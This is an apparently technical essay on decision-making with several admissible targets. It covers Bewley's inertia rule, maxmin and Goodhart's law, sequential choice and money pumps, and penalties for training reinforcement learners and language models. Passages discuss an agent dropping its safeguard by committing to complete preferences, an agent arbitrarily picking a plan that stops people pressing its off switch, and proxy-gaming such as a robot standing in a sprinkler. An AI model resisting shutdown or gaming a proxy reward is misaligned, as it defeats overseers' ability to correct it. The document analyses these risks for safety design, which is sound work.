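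Bewley's strictest form of inertia applies only to alternatives that come as a surprise. Ignoring foreseeable options can be a mistake. In one of his examples, a borrower ignores a small chance that someone will later offer insurance, and a different plan would have been better under every probability in the set.

Treating unranked options as equally good is also a mistake. Bales and colleagues describe someone who can save either their mother or their father and has no preference between the two. Offering free grief counselling only if the mother dies makes saving the father slightly better, but it doesn't settle the choice. If the options had been equally good, any small improvement to one would have settled it. An agent that treated unranked options as ties could let a tiny gain in the proxy decide whether to sacrifice one target for another.

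### From uncertain facts to uncertain targets

Bewley's investor knows what counts as a gain and is unsure of the facts. A designer with a list of targets has the opposite problem. Robert Aumann had studied incomplete preferences of this kind in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a general result about them. If an agent's preferences between lotteries are transitive and meet two further conditions, there is a set U of utility functions such that

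p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Independence requires that the ranking of p and q stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Continuity requires that if a ranking holds at every step of two converging sequences of lotteries, it also holds between their limits. The theorem also needs a technical restriction on the set of prizes. Any agent that satisfies these conditions therefore compares options exactly as the guard does, for some list of targets. First-order dominance is the case where U contains every increasing function.

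The set U is not quite unique. Dubra and colleagues show that multiplying any of the utility functions by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes none of the rankings. The designer therefore doesn't need a common scale for the targets, or to decide how many points of well-being equal one point of mathematics.

Aumann looked for a single utility function that agrees with every ranking the agent has, and Dubra and colleagues prove that one exists under their conditions. With a finite list of targets, any weighted average that gives each target positive weight is such a function. Maximizing it never leads to a dominated option. But the average also ranks the pairs that the agent had left unranked, and you can't tell from the average which pairs those were.

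The designer may be unsure of both facts and values. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) covers this case with a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function. One option is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every pair.

The result depends on which pairs of beliefs and values are on the list. Suppose two residents both support a new road. One likes visitors (worth 1 if more come and −1 if fewer come) and thinks there is an 80% chance the road will bring more. The other dislikes visitors, with the opposite values, and thinks there is an 80% chance it will bring fewer. Each expects a gain of 0.6, so the road passes if the list contains only their two pairs. But if the first resident's beliefs and the second resident's values are correct, the expected value is −0.6. A designer who doesn't know whose beliefs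 or whose values are correct should test all four combinations, and the road then fails.

### Six rules applied to one choice

Suppose a school can make one of three changes, and there are two admissible targets, mastery of the tested subjects and knowledge across all subjects. One of the changes, option b, might be to move time from science to reading. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Option | Gain under the first target | Gain under the second target | Lowest gain | Largest regret | Average gain |
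| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| b | 5 | −1 | −1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| c | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.35 |

The inertia rule permits a and c, which improve on the baseline under both targets. It rejects b because b loses 1 under the second target. It can't rank a against c, since each is better under one target. Bewley accepts that two people with identical preferences might choose differently here.

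**Maxmin** ranks each option by its worst result. The lowest gains are 0, 1, −1 and 1.2, so the school picks c.

**Minimax regret** picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available gain under each target is smallest. The best gain is 5 under the first target (from b) and 1.5 under the second (from c). Option a falls short of these by 3 and 0.5, option b by 0 and 2.5, and option c by 3.8 and 0. The largest shortfalls are therefore 3, 2.5 and 3.8, so the school picks b. A missed gain adds as much regret as an equal loss, so a ranks below b even though a harms neither target.

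**An equal-weight average** also ranks b first, at (5 − 1)/2 = 2. If w is the weight on the first target, b averages 6w − 1, a averages 1 + w and c averages 1.5 − 0.3w, so b has the highest average whenever w is above 0.4.

**Maximality** permits any option that no other option beats under every target. It excludes only the baseline, which a and c both beat under every target. Option b remains permitted because no other option gains as much under the first target.

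**E-admissibility**, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits any option that is best under at least one admissible weighting of the targets. Option c is best when w is below about 0.385, a is best between about 0.385 and 0.4, and b is best above 0.4, so all three qualify. If the list contained only the two original targets, without their weighted averages, a would not qualify, because it is best under neither.

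*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives an example where maximality and E-admissibility differ. Option f is worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other, g is worth the reverse, and h is worth 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state is between 25% and 75%. Neither f nor g beats h at every probability in that range, so maximality permits h. But at each probability, either f or g has an expected value of at least 0.5, so h is never best and E-admissibility excludes it. Maxmin still selects h, because f and g can each have an expected value as low as 0.25. If the agent can also choose between f and g by tossing a fair coin, maximality excludes h too, because the coin toss has an expected value of 0.5 at every probability.

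Three of the six rules also depend on the units. Suppose someone measures the second target on a scale with three times as many points, so that a becomes (2, 3), b becomes (5, −3) and c becomes (1.2, 4.5). Nothing about the school has changed, but all three rules now select a different option. The equal-weight average selects c, while maxmin and minimax regret select a. The inertia rule and maximality give the same answers as before, and so does E-admissibility as long as every weighting is allowed.

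*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) contrasts two rules for ranking options. Bewley's rule, like the guard, requires every distribution to agree, while the other needs the support of only one. Applied to targets, the second rule would let the school adopt b because of the first target alone. It ranks every pair of options, but its rankings aren't transitive. The baseline counts as at least as good as b because of the second target, and b counts as at least as good as a because of the first, but the baseline is worse than a under both.

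### Filtering first, then maximizing the proxy

The inertia rule leaves the school with a choice between a and c. A simple way to finish is a two-step rule:

1. Keep only the dominating improvements. If there are none, stay with the baseline.
2. Among those that remain, choose the one with the highest proxy score.

If test scores rise in line with the first target, the proxy scores of a, b and c are 2, 5 and 1.2. The first step removes b, and the second selects a. Without the first step, the school would choose b. The linear program for the cleaning robot worked the same way, with the first step as its constraints and the second as its objective.

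The proxy is safer to use in the second step because it can no longer make any admissible target worse than the baseline. Other rules become safe for the same reason.

| Rule | Choice among all the options | Choice after removing b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest proxy score | b | a |
| Equal-weight average | b | a |
| Minimax regret | b | a |
| Maxmin | c | c |

Using the proxy to choose among safe options can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose a fourth option gains only 0.1 under each target but produces the highest test scores, perhaps because it consists mostly of practice tests. It passes the first step, and a designer who follows the proxy then picks it over a and c, which are much better under both targets. This can happen only when the proxy is not an admissible target. Bewley's other assumption rules out such a choice, so the designer should also remove any option that another remaining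 option dominates.

What the first step removes matters more than the order of the steps. Schervish and colleagues note that Levi's full theory also works in stages, with E-admissibility first and then other considerations, such as security against bad outcomes. In the school's case, b survives the first stage, so the school would end up with b if it used the proxy as the second.

Randomizing also changes which options pass. A coin toss between a and b has an expected gain of 3.5 under the first target and exactly 0 under the second, so it is a dominating improvement, and its expected proxy score is higher than a's. If the school can alternate between the two timetables, the gains and losses under the second target may cancel out. But if it chooses once for many years, its pupils have a 50% chance of getting b for that whole period. A designer who objects to this should test each possible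 result of the coin toss separately.

### Measuring gains from the baseline

Maxmin selected a harmless option in the school's table partly because the baseline scored 0 under both targets. Suppose instead that the baseline is worth 10 under the first target and 0 under the second, and that the alternative is worth 1 under both. The baseline's lowest value is 0 and the alternative's is 1, so an agent using maxmin chooses the alternative, giving up 9 under the first target to gain 1 under the second.

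An axiom behind maxmin explains this. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, consider a government that consults several experts, such as epidemiologists at the start of a pandemic. If all the experts prefer one policy, the government adopts it. If they disagree, it adopts the policy with the best worst-case expected result. An earlier theorem by Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler derives this procedure from two axioms. The first requires the final ranking to respect unanimity. The second, called Default to Certainty, requires the government to prefer a certain option to an uncertain one unless all the experts find the uncertain one at least as good. In the example, the alternative is the certain option because it is worth 1 whichever target is right. The targets disagree, so the axiom requires the agent to leave the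 baseline.

When the admissible targets disagree, Bewley's rule favours the status quo, and maxmin favours the option with the most even results across the targets. Bewley observes that people who follow maxmin would be very likely to buy insurance, while people who follow his rule might not trade at all.

The remedy is to apply maxmin to changes from the baseline, as the methods of Syed and colleagues and of Petrik and colleagues do. The baseline's changes are (0, 0) and the alternative's are (−9, 1). Their lowest values are 0 and −9, so the agent keeps the baseline. Maxmin may still be uninformative when the list of targets is long. Bales and colleagues object that the worst possible outcome is often the same for every action, in which case a rule based only on the worst outcome permits every action.

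A rule can also protect the baseline too much. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study agents who accept a new option only if its worst case beats the status quo's best case. They intend this to model people who know the range of results an action can have but can't work out which result goes with which circumstance. With the baseline at (10, 0), such an agent would refuse (11, 1), because its worst case, 1, is less than the baseline's best case, 10. Bewley's rule accepts this change because it gains 1 under both targets.

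### Armstrong's case for averaging

The main opposing view is that an agent with a good enough account of its own uncertainty needs no special caution. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that behaviour alone can't reveal people's goals, has defended this view in several essays. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he argues that ordinary expected utility maximization can work well as long as the agent takes account of everything it knows and doesn't know. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) adds that if there is a good reason to expect caution to work, the agent can include that reason in its probabilities. It can then weigh the benefit of caution against other possible gains, which a fixed cautious rule can't do.

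Armstrong's simplest argument is in *All I know is Goodhart*. Let V be the proxy, U the target and W = U − V the difference. If the agent considers every W as likely as its opposite, −W, the differences average to zero. The expected value of U is then V, so the agent maximizes the proxy as if it were the target.

But people who worry about Goodhart's law know something more. They expect that maximizing the proxy will leave the target worse off than some default policy would. Writing π₀ for the default and π_V for the policy that maximizes the proxy, this means U(π₀) > U(π_V), or equivalently

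W(π₀) − W(π_V) > V(π_V) − V(π₀).

The right side is never negative, because π_V has the highest proxy score, so if some W satisfies the inequality, −W can't. The two no longer cancel out, and the agent stops maximizing V alone. The restriction also tightens as the agent becomes more capable, because a more capable agent can raise V further.

In Armstrong's example, a factory's proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal and its target is the number of real nails. If the error between proxy and target were reversed, the target would be twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would want.

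To illustrate the argument with the school's table, let the proxy be test scores, with values of 2, 5 and 1.2 for a, b and c. The second target, knowledge across all subjects, has values of 1, −1 and 1.5. Its mirror image is twice the test score minus the second target, which gives 3, 11 and 0.9. If the two targets are equally likely, their average is exactly the test score and the agent picks b. If the agent also knows that maximizing test scores is worse than the baseline, it can rule out the mirror image, under which b gains 11. Only the second target remains, so an agent that averages picks c and avoids the harm without a separate guard.

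The added knowledge is a very strong assumption, however. The school knows only that chasing test scores may do harm, and the first target, under which b is the best option, is still admissible. If the second target has probability q and the first has the rest, the agent drops b only when q is above 60%. An agent that set q at 19.3%, the rate of such failures in the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, would choose b, which has an average gain of 3.84, compared with 1.81 for a.

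Armstrong could reply that b is then the right choice, since a large and likely gain outweighs a small and unlikely loss. An agent that averages is also less willing to choose b when the possible loss is larger. If b lost 100 under the second target instead of 1, the agent would reject it once q rose above 2.9%. The guard rejects b in both cases.

Averaging can protect features that the agent isn't sure anyone values. In Neth's example, where 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, maximizing x alone took the world from (3, 3), worth 6, to a state worth 4.25. Suppose instead that the agent gives probability p to the target x + y and the rest to x alone, so that it maximizes x + py. With p = 50%, it ends at about (3.74, 2.74). If y matters, that is worth 6.47, close to the 6.58 it would get under the guard by maximizing x with no loss in y. With p = 25%, it ends at (4, 2), worth the same as the start,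 and with p = 10%, at about (4.18, 0.86), worth only 5.05. The agent therefore does no harm here if it initially gives at least a 25% probability to y mattering as much as x. In all three cases, it also ends with more x than the guard would have allowed, which is a gain if y turns out not to matter.

### What averaging requires of the prior

These results depend on the agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with, and the prior must include the features that matter. Armstrong concedes that the Goodhart problem remains if the agent misses some key variables, and the guard has the same weakness.

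The probabilities must also be about right, which the guard doesn't require. The reply *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* asks whether the agent's beliefs are calibrated, meaning that things it considers 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Maximizing the average is the best an agent can do according to its own probabilities, but this is no evidence that those probabilities match the world. An agent that gave y a 10% chance of mattering would see nothing wrong with ending at (4.18, 0.86).

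Small errors in the weights can change the choice. In the school's case, as the weight on the first target rises from 0.38 to 0.41, the best option changes from c to a and then to b. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, makes the same point with a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. Of his six bets, one is best if the chance is below 40%, another if it is between 40% and two-thirds, and a third if it is higher. Someone who picks a single probability between 28% and 70% for convenience is in effect picking the bet arbitrarily.

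An agent that knows the proxy fails at its maximum may also learn little from this about other policies. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* points out that if W could be any function, its value at π_V carries almost no information about its value elsewhere. The agent can move to a slightly different policy that scores nearly as high on the proxy and fails in some other way. The prior therefore has to relate failures at different policies, for example by making any policy with an extreme proxy score suspect.

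Finally, averaging requires the targets to share a scale. An average of test points and well-being points is meaningless until someone decides how many of one are worth one of the other. A designer who has such a scale and good evidence about the probabilities can reasonably prefer averaging, particularly for choices that are easy to reverse. When the evidence is poor, assigning the targets equal probabilities mostly reflects ignorance, and the guard has the advantage of not using those probabilities.

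As a middle course, a designer who can't defend a single prior may be able to defend a range of priors and apply Bewley's rule to all of them. If w is the probability that the first target is right, the average gain from b is 6w − 1, which is positive when w is above one-sixth. So if the designer is sure that w is at least 20%, b beats the baseline under every admissible prior, and the agent may adopt it. This protects the expected gain across the targets, but b still lowers the second target by 1, and that target may be the right one. If the second target is something like a patient's survival, the designer should keep testing it separately.

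## Making many decisions in a row

An agent that works for months may make thousands of changes, each starting from the result of the last. If the agent accepts only dominating improvements, and each one becomes the new baseline, it can't drift into a state worse than the one it started from.

### A chain of improvements never ends below its start

Let x₀ be the starting state and let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the states after each accepted change. For any target u,

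u(xₙ) − u(x₀) = [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

If u is admissible, no bracket is negative, so the total can't be negative. The final state is therefore at least as good as the start under every admissible target. It is better under at least one, because the first step raised some admissible target and no later step lowered it. For the same reason, the agent can never return to a state it has left.

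The argument assumes that the list of targets stays the same, that every test is correct, and that the agent tests each change from its current state. Suppose a clinic has two backup generators and needs only one. Selling either generator raises money and leaves the patients just as safe, so either sale would pass. If two managers each test the sale of a different generator against the original baseline, both sales go ahead and the clinic has no backup. If they test the second sale after the first has gone through, it fails because only one generator is left.

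When outcomes are uncertain and the tests compare averages, the argument protects only the average of each target. Suppose there is one admissible target, and each change multiplies it by 2.1 or by 0 at even odds. The average rises by 5% each time, so every change passes. But after ten changes, the target has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being zero. Adding a concave target to the list, such as the square root of the original, would prevent this, because the first change would lower the average square root by about 28% and the agent would refuse it.

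An agent that kept comparing with the original state would also never end below it, but it could lose gains it had already made. The school in the last section could adopt option a, which gains 2 and 1 under the two targets, and later replace it with the option that gains only 0.1 under each. Resetting the baseline after each change prevents this, but it also makes the order of the offers matter more. The school will keep whichever of a and c it adopts first and refuse the other.

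### When the list of targets changes

If the designer learns something and removes targets from the list, the guarantee still holds for those that remain, because they were on the list from the beginning and no earlier change lowered them. Later changes can lower a removed target, but this does harm only if it was the true one.

Adding a target after the agent has acted can break the guarantee. Suppose the list has two targets and the agent makes a change that raises both from 1 to 2. The designer then adds a third target, which the same change had lowered from 1 to 0. Under the inertia rule, the agent cannot undo this damage, because going back would lower the first two targets. The school with the free glasses would be in this position if it waited until the learning anxiety of pupils who study little had risen before adding their welfare as a target.

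The designer can fix this by overriding the rule, restoring the old state and testing again from there with the longer list. Restoring the old state is easy for a computer program with saved copies but often impossible for anything else. This is another reason to begin with a long list and shorten it later, since the guarantee covers only the targets that were on the list at every step.

### Gains on the far side of an unranked option

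The inertia rule has a cost that appears only over several decisions. Suppose there are two targets and three options, with these values:

A = (1, 1), A+ = (1.1, 1.1), B = (2, 0).

A+ is better than A under both targets, and B is unranked against both A and A+.

An agent that holds A is offered B. If it accepts, it will then be offered A+; otherwise, it will get no more offers. Under the inertia rule it refuses B, because the second target would fall from 1 to 0, so it never reaches A+. It would still refuse B if the value of A+ were raised to (100, 100).

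An agent that accepts every unranked swap would reach A+, but other sequences can leave it much worse off. If it starts with A+, it may swap to B and then to A, which is worse than A+ under both targets. It could then swap A for B again, and B for (0.9, 0.9). After ten rounds like this it would be down to (0.1, 0.1), although every swap was between unranked options. The inertia rule prevents this kind of loss but can miss gains that require accepting an unranked swap first.

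In *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (2009), the economist Michael Mandler uses such sequences to tell unranked options apart from equally good ones. A series of swaps can leave an agent worse off if the options are unranked, but not if they are equally good. In the *Introduction* to the 2025 book *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler therefore defends keeping the status quo, and adds that an agent that does this and accepts every better offer won't end up with anything worse than it could have reached by trading differently.

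This is true if the offers don't depend on what the agent holds. Suppose the agent ends with x, although a better option y came up along the way. By the chain argument, whatever it held when y came up was no better than x. So y was an improvement at that moment, and the agent would have taken it and could not have ended with something worse. But the conclusion fails for A+, because only an agent that holds B is offered it. Such cases are common outside trading. For example, a school may have to close its science laboratory for a term to build a better one.

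### Can others exploit an agent with incomplete preferences?

A money pump is a sequence of trades that an agent accepts even though it ends up with less than it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete. His simplest example is the sequence from A+ to B to A. He concedes that it isn't a reliable way to exploit anyone, because nothing forces the agent to make the second swap. If the agent stops at B, the other party has merely exchanged one thing for another.

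The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a simple defence in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. For example, after trading A+ for B, it refuses to trade B for A.

Thornley also proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. Forbidding Y would conflict with the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

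Gustafsson objects to this kind of defence on the grounds that A+ is a sunk cost. Once the agent holds B, it can no longer have A+, so A+ should not affect what it does next. The objection rests on Decision-Tree Separability, his name for the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still open. He uses this principle to build a stronger money pump, which works on a cautious agent that can't predict how it will choose between unranked options.

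In a version that uses the numbers given here, the agent holds A and gets up to four offers, one at a time. Accepting one ends the sequence. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | Value | What the agent concludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth | (1.9, −0.1) | Unranked against A, so it might accept or refuse |
| Third | B, or (2, 0) | It should accept, since refusing risks (1.9, −0.1) and can't lead to anything better than B |
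| Second | (0.8, 0.8) | Refusing leads to B, which is unranked against this offer, so it might accept or refuse |
| First | (0.9, 0.9) | It should accept, since refusing risks (0.8, 0.8) and can't lead to anything better than this offer |

The agent therefore accepts the first offer and ends with (0.9, 0.9), although it could have kept (1, 1) by refusing everything.

An agent that follows the inertia rule does refuse everything, and it can predict that it will. Under Gustafsson's principle, it is irrational to let the original holding settle the choice in this way, but a designer can still build an agent that keeps a record of its baseline. It is also debatable whether attention to the past is irrational here. *Choices without preferences* (2025) develops a rational analysis of choice with incomplete preferences and applies it to several supposed anomalies, including the sunk cost effect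 and people's attachment to the status quo.

### Would the agent give up the guard by itself?

The missed offer of A+ underlies a second dispute, which began in AI safety. Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that agents with incomplete preferences follow dominated strategies and have a reason to commit themselves to complete preferences. If they are right, an agent might choose to remove the guard.

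They picture the agent as a committee in which any member can veto a swap. In this example, each target has one representative. Suppose the agent starts with A half the time and is offered B, and starts with B the other half and is offered A+. The second target's representative vetoes the move to B, and the first target's representative vetoes the move to A+, so the agent ends with A half the time and B half the time.

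Suppose both representatives agree in advance to give up these vetoes. The agent ends with B half the time and A+ half the time. B is as frequent as before, and A+ has replaced A, so the average result rises from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.55, 0.55). If one kind of offer is more common, the committee can restore the balance by accepting that offer only some of the time, at random. For example, if the agent starts with A three-quarters of the time, it should accept B only one time in three.

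In the even case, the agreement gives the agent a complete ranking, with A+ first, B second and A last. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, because the committee can always gain by ranking the options it had left unranked.

A guard that tests averages would approve this agreement, since each target's average rises. But whenever the agent starts with A, it now swaps to B, and the second target falls from 1 to 0. The designer can block the agreement by testing each starting point separately, because it fails when the agent starts with A.

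Thornley replies that Wentworth and Lorell assume a short-sighted veto rule, which compares each offer only with what the agent holds at the time. An agent that looks ahead can compare whole sequences of trades and reject any that is worse than another available one. Even with incomplete preferences, an agent that knows B leads to A+ won't settle for A. If it doesn't know this, it won't notice that it missed anything and has no reason to change.

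Wentworth objects that real agents are usually in between, because they expect offers without knowing which ones will come. Thornley answers that such an agent can treat B as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance of then being offered A+, the plan of taking B, and then A+ if it is offered, averages (1.55, 0.55). That plan is unranked against A, so neither choice is a mistake by the agent's own standards.

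Thornley's reply is a better defence of incomplete preferences than of the guard. An agent that planned before it knew whether it would start with A or B could make the same swaps as the committee and raise both averages, without any agreement. Thornley also grants that training might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, even if the agent has no reason to change them.

### Choosing between whole plans

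Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives conditions under which looking ahead is enough. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, extends a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). At each point, the agent discards any plan still open to it that is worse than another, and any that it considers equal to a discarded one. Among the rest, it avoids plans that were worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. An agent that has moved from A+ to B therefore won't continue to A.

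Petersen proves that agents using this rule never follow a dominated plan, provided that their preferences contain no cycles and they know what choices and chances lie ahead. The result covers agents that predict their own later choices and work backwards. It also covers agents that start on whichever plan looks acceptable and reconsider as they go, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. Agents that choose a plan once and stick to it (philosophers call this resolute choice) avoid dominated plans by construction.

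Avoiding dominated plans is a weaker requirement than the guard. The table shows where the agent ends up under four rules.

| Rule | Starts with A and can reach A+ only through B | Starts with A+ and can swap to B, then to A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept only dominating improvements | A | A+ |
| Accept every unranked swap | A+ | A |
| Follow any undominated plan | A+ or B | A+ or B |
| Follow an undominated plan that ends in a dominating improvement, or else stay | A+ | A+ |

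Petersen's agent follows the third rule. It never ends with A, but it may choose B and let the second target fall to zero. Only the fourth rule, which applies the guard to the end of each plan, gives the best safe result in both cases.

Some critics doubt that the agent's preferences are still incomplete in any useful sense once it has picked a plan, because from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replies that this confuses what the agent chose with what it was free to choose. Petersen gives the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water and picks one arbitrarily. Anyone who sees which way it is walking can predict where it will end up, but the mule would have been just as willing to go the other way.

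A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* finds this unhelpful for safety because an agent might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses its off switch, and then actively stop people from pressing it. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans at the start is not enough to prevent this, and relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal.

The problem can also grow when the agent discovers options it had not foreseen, because its earlier choices may then force it to favour one unranked option over another. Petersen proves a limit on this when the options fall into separate groups and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. At least as many options then stay open as there are groups. But the guard's rankings usually lack this structure. For example, (2.2, 1.2) is better than both A and B, which are unranked against each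 other.

### Plans that might stop halfway

The guard can safely approve the plan from A through B to A+ only if nothing can stop the agent at B. The first thing that could stop it is the inertia rule itself. If B becomes the new baseline when the agent arrives, the agent will refuse to move to A+, because the first target would fall from 2 to 1.1, and it will be stuck at B with the second target at zero. To avoid this, the agent has to keep A as its baseline until the plan is complete.

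This complicates the usual methods of planning. Dynamic programming solves the later stages of a problem without regard to how the agent reached them. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) notes that under resolute choice, what to do at a later stage can depend on options outside that stage, so dynamic programming is at best an auxiliary tool. A designer may be able to solve this by recording the original baseline as part of the agent's state. The same paper also sees a fundamental problem in whether people are psychologically able to stick to such plans. A program may be better at sticking to them, but the money can still run out, or the other party can withdraw the offer of A+.

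If the plan might end at B, the designer has to compare B with A, and B fails. A designer who tests only averages can accept a small risk of interruption. If the second target ends at 0 when the plan is interrupted and at 1.1 when it is completed, its average is at least 1 as long as the chance of completion is about 91% or more. If each stage has a 1% chance of interruption, with a similar loss whenever it happens, the plan can have at most nine stages. A nine-stage plan still leaves the second target at zero in nearly 9% of cases.

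Time spent at B can matter too. If the values are amounts per day, each day at B loses 1 under the second target, and each later day at A+ gains back only 0.1, so it takes ten days at A+ to make up for one day at B. At the same rates, a school that closes its laboratory for one term would need ten terms to make up the loss.

A guaranteed way to return from B to A solves part of the problem. The worst place the agent can end up is then A, so the plan passes again, apart from the time the agent spends at B. For example, the school could keep its old laboratory equipment until the new laboratory works.

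Sometimes the designer interrupts the agent, and may need it to stop at once because a target is missing. An agent that resists interruption to finish its plan would prevent that correction. To be able to stop the agent at any moment, the designer must require every intermediate state to be at least as good as the baseline or to have a safe way back to it. If there is no safe way back from B, the agent must refuse B and give up A+.

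## Training reinforcement learners and language models under the rule

The tests described so far require the designer to work out how a change affects every admissible target. This is rarely possible with a neural network, because training makes thousands of small updates and the designer sees only samples of the resulting behaviour. Several training methods still include some version of the guard. A method enforces the rule if it can only produce a dominating improvement or the baseline itself. It approximates the rule if it would meet that condition with perfect optimization and exact measurements. It only encourages dominating improvement if even a perfect run can end with a policy worse than the baseline under some admissible target.

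### A penalty for leaving the baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues use the list of targets based on correlation, where r is the correlation between proxy and target over the states and actions that the baseline visits. They prove that for every target on this list,

target gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²).

Both gains are changes from the baseline, in units of each reward's standard deviation under the baseline. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved. It is the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state and action to how often the baseline does, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If the baseline splits its time evenly between two activities and the new policy splits it 75 to 25, χ² is 0.25. If the new policy always does something that the baseline does 20% of the time, χ² is 4. If the new policy ever does something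 that the baseline never does, the guarantee no longer holds.

The designer can't measure the target gain, so the agent maximizes the part in brackets instead. This amounts to maximizing

proxy return − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the baseline. A weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty. For example, λ is 0.6σ when r = 0.8 and about 0.95σ when r = 0.3.

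An agent that maximized this objective perfectly would follow the inertia rule. Staying with the baseline incurs no penalty, so the agent leaves only if the proxy gain exceeds the penalty, and in that case no target on the list can fall. The square root matters because √χ² shrinks in proportion to the size of the change, as the proxy gain does, so the penalty can outweigh the gain however small the change is. Without the root, the penalty would shrink with the square of the change, and some small change would nearly always look worthwhile. The method therefore approximates the rule, but it doesn't promise any improvement, since the agent may find no policy whose proxy gain exceeds the penalty.

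The penalty covers the states the agent reaches as well as its actions. In one simulation, an agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy rewards it for spending less on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the baseline, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost all penalties based only on differences in actions fail to guarantee anything about the true reward.

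They tested the penalty on five tasks: the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, a tomato-watering robot, and a language model. The robot's proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. For the language model, the proxy was a small neural network that scores responses, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. They mainly compared the penalty with one based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between action probabilities, which is the usual penalty for language models. The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds.

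| Task | Baseline | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | √χ² penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
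| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |

Every agent performed far worse than the baseline without a penalty and better than it with the √χ² penalty. The KL penalty prevented the worst damage but produced no real improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks. In the tomato task, the penalized agent beat the one trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward must have stopped short of the best policy.

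These results use the best value of λ in each case, and finding it required the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to set λ from an estimate of r and might do worse.

### Maximizing the worst case over correlated targets

Liu and colleagues train the agent directly against the worst target with a given correlation. To find that target, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the baseline. Any target with correlation r is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If G is the proxy gain, the proxy's share of the target contributes rG. The remainder could be anything uncorrelated with the proxy, and the most it can lose is √(χ² − G²), which is the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy gain doesn't account for. This gives their Theorem 1:

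target gain ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

The agent maximizes the right side. A change is sure to do no harm when the right side is zero or more, so rG must be at least as large as the term after it. Squaring both gives

r²G² ≥ (1 − r²)(χ² − G²),

and collecting the terms in G² gives

G ≥ √(1 − r²) × √χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound reaches zero at the same point, so the same changes are safe under both methods. The condition is also the earlier angle test, with each state and action weighted by how often the baseline visits it. A change that passes at one value of the correlation r passes at any higher value, so the designer needs only a lower limit on r.

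Suppose r = 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) = 0.6.

| | Small change | Large change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy gain, G | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| χ² | 0.25 | 4 |
| Gain needed, 0.6 × √χ² | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Worst-case change in the target | +0.14 | −0.24 |
| Result | passes | fails |

An agent that maximized the proxy would choose the large change. Many targets would then rise, but at least one target with a correlation of 0.8 would fall by 0.24. The bound in Theorem 1 is exact, whereas the earlier bound gives slightly lower figures, 0.125 and −0.25.

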